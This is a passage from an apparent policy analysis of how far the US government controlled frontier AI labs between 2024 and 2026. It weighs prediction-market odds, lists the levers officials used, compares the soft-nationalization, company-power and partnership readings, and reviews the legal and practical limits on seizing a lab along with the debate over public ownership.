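Nationalization therefore accounts for less than an eighth of the government-led cases. Consortiums and contractors account for about two-thirds, and those arrangements would look more like fusion than seizure. Prediction markets on nationalization tend not to count them. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*, for example, explicitly excludes a relationship like the one between the government and its military contractors.

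The experts put the chance of a government-led project at 40 percent, compared with 28 percent for the professional forecasters. The forecasts were very uncertain, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent. An older forecast also suggested that government ownership was unlikely. In December 2024, 69 people on Metaculus put the chance that a nationalized organization would develop the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 12 percent.

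### What the odds can say about control

The odds are decent evidence that people who follow the subject take nationalization seriously but mostly don't expect it. They are much worse evidence about who controls the labs. The government's actions on Fable and GPT-5.6 would not clearly have settled any of these contracts as yes. The Metaculus question, for instance, is about a "formal" veto, while OpenAI was responding to a request. But Polymarket's contract would pay out in full if the Treasury received a few nonvoting OpenAI shares as a gift.

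The odds are therefore weak evidence of whether the United States is moving toward state command of AI. A better contract would cover whether a federal official will order a lab to hold back a new model for at least 30 days, and whether the lab will obey.

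## How analysts interpret the same record

Analysts mostly agree on what the government did to the frontier labs between 2024 and 2026, but disagree on what it means. Some think the state is gradually taking control. Others think the government depends too heavily on technology companies to control them. A third group sees a partnership in which both sides gain and neither wants formal rules.

### Soft nationalization

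This reading rests on Cheng and Katzke's premise that controlling a lab is less burdensome for the government than owning it. Each new security concern should therefore lead officials to impose more controls, or stricter ones, and they would take over a lab only as a last resort.

The Cairo Review argues that control is already shifting toward the state and describes the likely order of steps. Officials first learn what the labs are doing through reports and tests. They then gain a say over risky releases and over who may use a model. After that, they bring the labs into classified work and claim priority on computing power. Washington would seriously consider a formal takeover only if these steps failed, or after a crisis.

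This table checks the record against the thirteen sets of levers that Cheng and Katzke described in 2024. "Pulled" means that officials used at least one measure from the set, however mild or brief. "Threatened" includes measures that officials have only discussed or planned.

| Set of levers | Position by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of labs | Anthropic promised early access to future models to get Fable back; other labs' tests are voluntary | Pulled |
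| Management of labs | No federal board seats or approval of executives | Ignored |
| Joint projects | Pentagon contracts and the Genesis Mission | Pulled |
| Limits on development | Trump ended the duty to report large training runs | Dropped |
| Limits on customers | Foreigners lost access to Fable; officials approved GPT-5.6's first users | Pulled |
| Limits on uses | Anthropic promised to disclose malicious use | Pulled |
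| Limits on computing | Chip export licenses, aimed mainly at Chinese companies | Pulled |
| Rules for staff | The Fable order shut out Anthropic's foreign employees | Pulled |
| Control of research | No order to classify a lab's research or hand it over | Ignored |
| Cybersecurity rules | Congress told the Pentagon to write standards for its contractors | Threatened |
| Containment rules | Trump warned of penalties for labs whose agents breach government systems | Threatened |
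| Shareholding | Trump said he "might" take stakes | Threatened |
| Profits and taxes | Officials reportedly discussed sharing the labs' profits | Threatened |

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) cites the reports behind the last entry in the record.

Officials pulled six of the thirteen levers in about two years, but that count may overstate how quickly control is shifting toward the state, because the Fable dispute contributed to four of the six. Without it, officials would have pulled only three: contracts, chip controls and the customer limits that OpenAI accepted on request. Chip controls are older than Cheng and Katzke's paper, and contracts alone are weak evidence. Officials would also find it hard to keep the staff lever pulled for long because, as Lawfare points out, a ban on foreign nationals locks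 most of the labs' own engineers out of their flagship models.

The theory also predicts that controls will build up. Yet nobody has replaced the reporting duty that Trump abolished, and no lab needs federal approval for a training run.

The timing fits the theory better. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington toward harder control:

- a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, for instance in hacking or biology
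- a major training run or new ability that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a Chinese breakthrough or a similar shock from abroad.

Mythos was an early version of the danger threshold, and within three months of its disclosure the government had restricted two models. But the Cairo Review also expected the Fable dispute to strengthen the case for a formal review process with clearer legal authority. Six months later, the administration has produced a secret framework and an accord, both voluntary. The article also predicted that control would advance more through improvised responses to crises than through laws, and that prediction has held up well so far.

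### Company power

Toh and Mullins start their account with the Second World War, when government planners allocated scarce materials to industry and set prices and wages. By the end of the 1970s, the government was handing more and more technology development to companies, and it lost much of its ability to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Officials expected competition to make innovation faster and cheaper. After the Cold War, however, defense firms merged into a handful of dominant suppliers, and costs did not fall.

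On this view, AI is the latest example. Taxpayers funded the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the government. The military mostly rents its AI, which limits its ability to inspect the models and data that guide its decisions.

The argument is stronger for Palantir than for the frontier labs. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in a little over six months, so Anthropic had little leverage over it. But the replacements were other companies' models, and many users kept working in Palantir's Maven platform. Replacing the platform that holds the military's data would probably be much harder than replacing one of the models that run on it.

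The government's dependence on the AI industry also doesn't mean that companies can defy the government. Anthropic shut off Fable within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter. Companies' influence on policy is better evidence of their power. Technology leaders helped soften the June order, and contractors got the GSA to weaken its neutrality clause.

Other companies may also hold some power over labs. The Cairo Review notes that Amazon's cloud division reportedly warned about Fable, and suggests that cloud providers could become "quasi-regulators" of the models they host. A lab that rents its computers from Amazon would then need to satisfy Amazon as well as the government.

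Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise and its control over military data. They don't propose a takeover, and they want the government to keep buying commercial technology where that makes sense.

### Partnership

The labs need electricity, permits, chips and customers. Officials want the best models, a lead over China and the economic growth that comes with data centers. A formal law would restrict both sides, because officials would have to treat companies consistently and companies would have to obey. Under an informal arrangement, officials can ask for favors and the labs can say that nobody forced them.

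The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how the AI industry quickly lost interest in regulation and the government changed its position just as fast. Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential," and fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

The partnership reading can also explain why a company would offer the government shares. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) that companies expect favorable policy worth more than the stock they give up. Such a trade would benefit the companies' owners, but not necessarily the public.

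Partnership is a weaker claim than fusion, because partners can benefit from each other and remain free to leave. It explains the September accord and the secret testing framework well. It explains the blacklisting of Anthropic less well, unless the government was punishing a partner for breaking ranks. That explanation is plausible, but if cooperation and punishment both count as evidence of partnership, almost nothing could disprove the partnership claim.

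GPT-5.6 is a better test because OpenAI had been cooperative. Officials still restricted its launch more than the company expected. A supporter of this reading could answer that a two-week delay was a small favor to a useful ally, and that seems fair.

The labs' requests for rules are harder to explain as partnership. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI asked Congress for more safeguards, according to Lichtenberg. By October, Anthropic was promoting a draft bill that would let regulators block models that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Companies risk little by asking for laws they don't expect Congress to pass, as Altman's record suggests. But it would be odd for a company trying to avoid formal rules to request a detailed power to block releases, so partnership describes the White House's dealings with OpenAI better than its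 dealings with Anthropic.

### Could Washington take over a lab?

#### What the president can do alone

Steelworkers called a national strike for April 9, 1952. President Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger national defense, so he ordered his commerce secretary to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the mill owners argued before the Supreme Court that Truman had made law, which only Congress may do. They won six to three.

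The justices in the majority disagreed about how far the principle went. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on the case, only Hugo Black and William Douglas insisted that a president needs specific authority from the Constitution or a statute to seize private property. Justice Robert Jackson set out the test that lawyers now use most in a separate opinion. In the passage reproduced by Open Casebook, he wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress.

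A president who seized OpenAI by executive order would probably be close to that point, because Congress has let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse. The ruling would be much less of an obstacle if Congress authorized the seizure by law.

#### What the government would have to pay

Even with such a law, the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The legal scholar Ilya Somin applies this to Senator Sanders's plan in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He argues that taking half of a company's stock is a confiscation even if Congress calls it a tax. Taking only part of the property doesn't avoid the compensation requirement, because the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small piece of roof for a cable box.

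Full compensation would be very expensive. At the $1.4 trillion valuation reported in September, OpenAI alone would cost about 45 times as much as all the corporate investments the administration has made since January 2025:

$1,400 billion / $30.8 billion = about 45.

Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains why the government might have to pay even if it took only the model. A mathematical process produces a model's weights without a human author, so copyright probably doesn't protect them, and companies rely on trade secrecy instead. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be private property under the Fifth Amendment.

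Musser is mainly concerned with laws that make companies publish their secrets, which destroys the legal protection. If officials copied the weights and kept them secret, the lab could keep selling its model and might have a weaker claim. Courts would usually consider how much value the owner lost, whether the action upset reasonable expectations about the investment, and how closely it resembled an ordinary seizure. They have also allowed some emergency takings without compensation. Musser stresses that the law is unsettled, so a lab and the government could each have a serious case in court.

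#### What the government would get

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, Hallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, sets the legal questions aside and assumes that a determined government would find a way to take one over. He argues that the government might gain little, because labs have no fixed recipe for making a leading model and rely on the largely unwritten judgment of a few researchers. These researchers can easily change employers, and many are rich enough to quit. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and still hadn't caught up when he wrote.

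He imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual because staff stop making extra effort. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and the lab has to reorganize their teams. Investors begin to worry about political risk, which makes it harder for the company to pay for computing it has already ordered. The government rescues the company in return for board seats, and security rules slow the work further. By the end, officials control a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

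This is a thought experiment, but part of it has since been tested. Hallard expected threats alone to begin cutting off a lab's funding. Yet after the blacklisting, Anthropic's valuation rose and the company went on to disclose Mythos. The test was incomplete, because a judge blocked the harshest measures and nobody made Anthropic retrain a model. Still, investors and staff seem harder to scare than he assumed.

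Hallard also gives a good reason to doubt his own argument, which is that labs are trying to automate research. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, but one with 15 executives overseeing automated systems would look more like an ordinary defense contractor. A government could wait for that to happen, a strategy he calls "nationalization by patience."

#### Why threats can work anyway

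These obstacles don't stop officials from getting what they want by threatening a company. Somin concedes that regulatory pressure and subsidies are "less obviously unconstitutional" than confiscation. Threats can also take effect before anyone settles whether they are legal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reported that companies began moving away from Anthropic's tools within days of Hegseth's announcement, when the Pentagon had not yet said which law it was using.

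The administration has used similar pressure elsewhere. Trump told defense contractors to stop buying back their shares and to limit their chief executives' pay, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). A controlling shareholder might make such decisions, but Trump demanded them without owning the companies.

Threats helped officials get delays, restricted launches and promises of access, all of which a lab could grant without abandoning a public commitment. They did not make Anthropic give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pressure may therefore influence when a model comes out but do little to change what its developer is willing to build.

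### The campaign for public ownership, and against it

Palantir's Alex Karp warned his fellow executives that if companies boast that AI let them fire most of their workers, they "might as well just go sign up for Bernie Sanders' manifesto." He had made the argument more crudely in March, in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, when he warned that an industry that took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military would be nationalized. Karp sells to the military, so he has an interest in other companies cooperating with it. But Lichtenberg reports that tech layoffs in 2026 had passed 142,000 by early June, so Karp had reason to expect public anger.

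Supporters of public ownership want it for different reasons. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders argues largely from fairness. He contends that the labs built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share the wealth.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that if investors abandon the two companies, the government should turn their research teams into national laboratories and run their data centers like public utilities. This would avoid much of the compensation problem, because a failed company costs little to buy. But it would make Hallard's problem worse, because the plan would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let unhappy staff leave. That might work if the whole industry had collapsed and nobody else was hiring. By May, however,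 Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter, with annualized revenue of nearly $47 billion.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the government should use the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies without paying their owners. As evidence of the danger, he cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. A real emergency would be his best argument against the Fifth Amendment's requirement to compensate owners, but Congress let the seizure power he would need lapse. Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming part of the security state, yet a seizure under a defense law would put the labs under the president who runs that state.

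Others on the left share this worry. Meyerson (2026), writing about Trump's corporate stakes, quotes the socialist Michael Harrington: "any idiot can nationalize a company." The magazine Jacobin published both sides of the debate in July. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls for going further than the senator, while *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that AI is a tool for weakening workers no matter who owns it.

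Thierer rejects every version, including small stakes and profit-sharing, which he calls "soft" nationalization. (Cheng and Katzke use the term much more broadly.) He argues that competition is how people find out which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would start choosing winners. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Bloomberg, the former New York mayor, likewise warned that stakes would lead to "cronyism." The Cato Institute (2026) blames Trump's earlier stakes for setting the precedent that Senator Sanders now wants to extend.

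These essays show that the idea has moved well beyond the socialist left, but writing an essay takes little commitment, and there are fewer signs of the idea in legislation. Besides Sanders's bill, the Cairo Review found a reference to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in a draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator. It regards the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

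### What would prove each side wrong

Most of these writers don't say what result would change their minds. Schneier and Nathan Sanders come closest, because they would nationalize the labs only if the market rejected them. For the others, the table lists the evidence that would most weaken their arguments.

| Position | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Soft nationalization | Models become much more dangerous by 2028, but officials pull no new levers |
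| Company power | The Pentagon replaces Maven itself as easily as it replaced Claude |
| Partnership | The White House backs a law that lets officials block releases, and uses it on a friendly lab |
| Hallard: seizure ruins a lab | A lab under government control keeps its researchers and stays at the frontier for two years |
| Karp: the public will demand nationalization | AI eliminates many more jobs, but Congress still shows little interest in public ownership |
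| Schneier and Nathan Sanders: failing labs should become public | OpenAI and Anthropic make steady profits |
| Ackerman: AI is too dangerous for private owners | Private labs under ordinary regulation go years without a serious accident |
| Thierer: government ownership stifles innovation | A publicly owned lab matches the best private models at a similar cost |

If a leading lab publicly refuses to delay a model, soft nationalization predicts that officials will issue a binding order and win in court, while company power predicts that they will back down. If the government and the labs are partners, they would probably settle the matter before the public heard about it. If David Sacks is right that Anthropic refused a request before it received the Fable order, that dispute supports soft nationalization, though no court ruled on the order.
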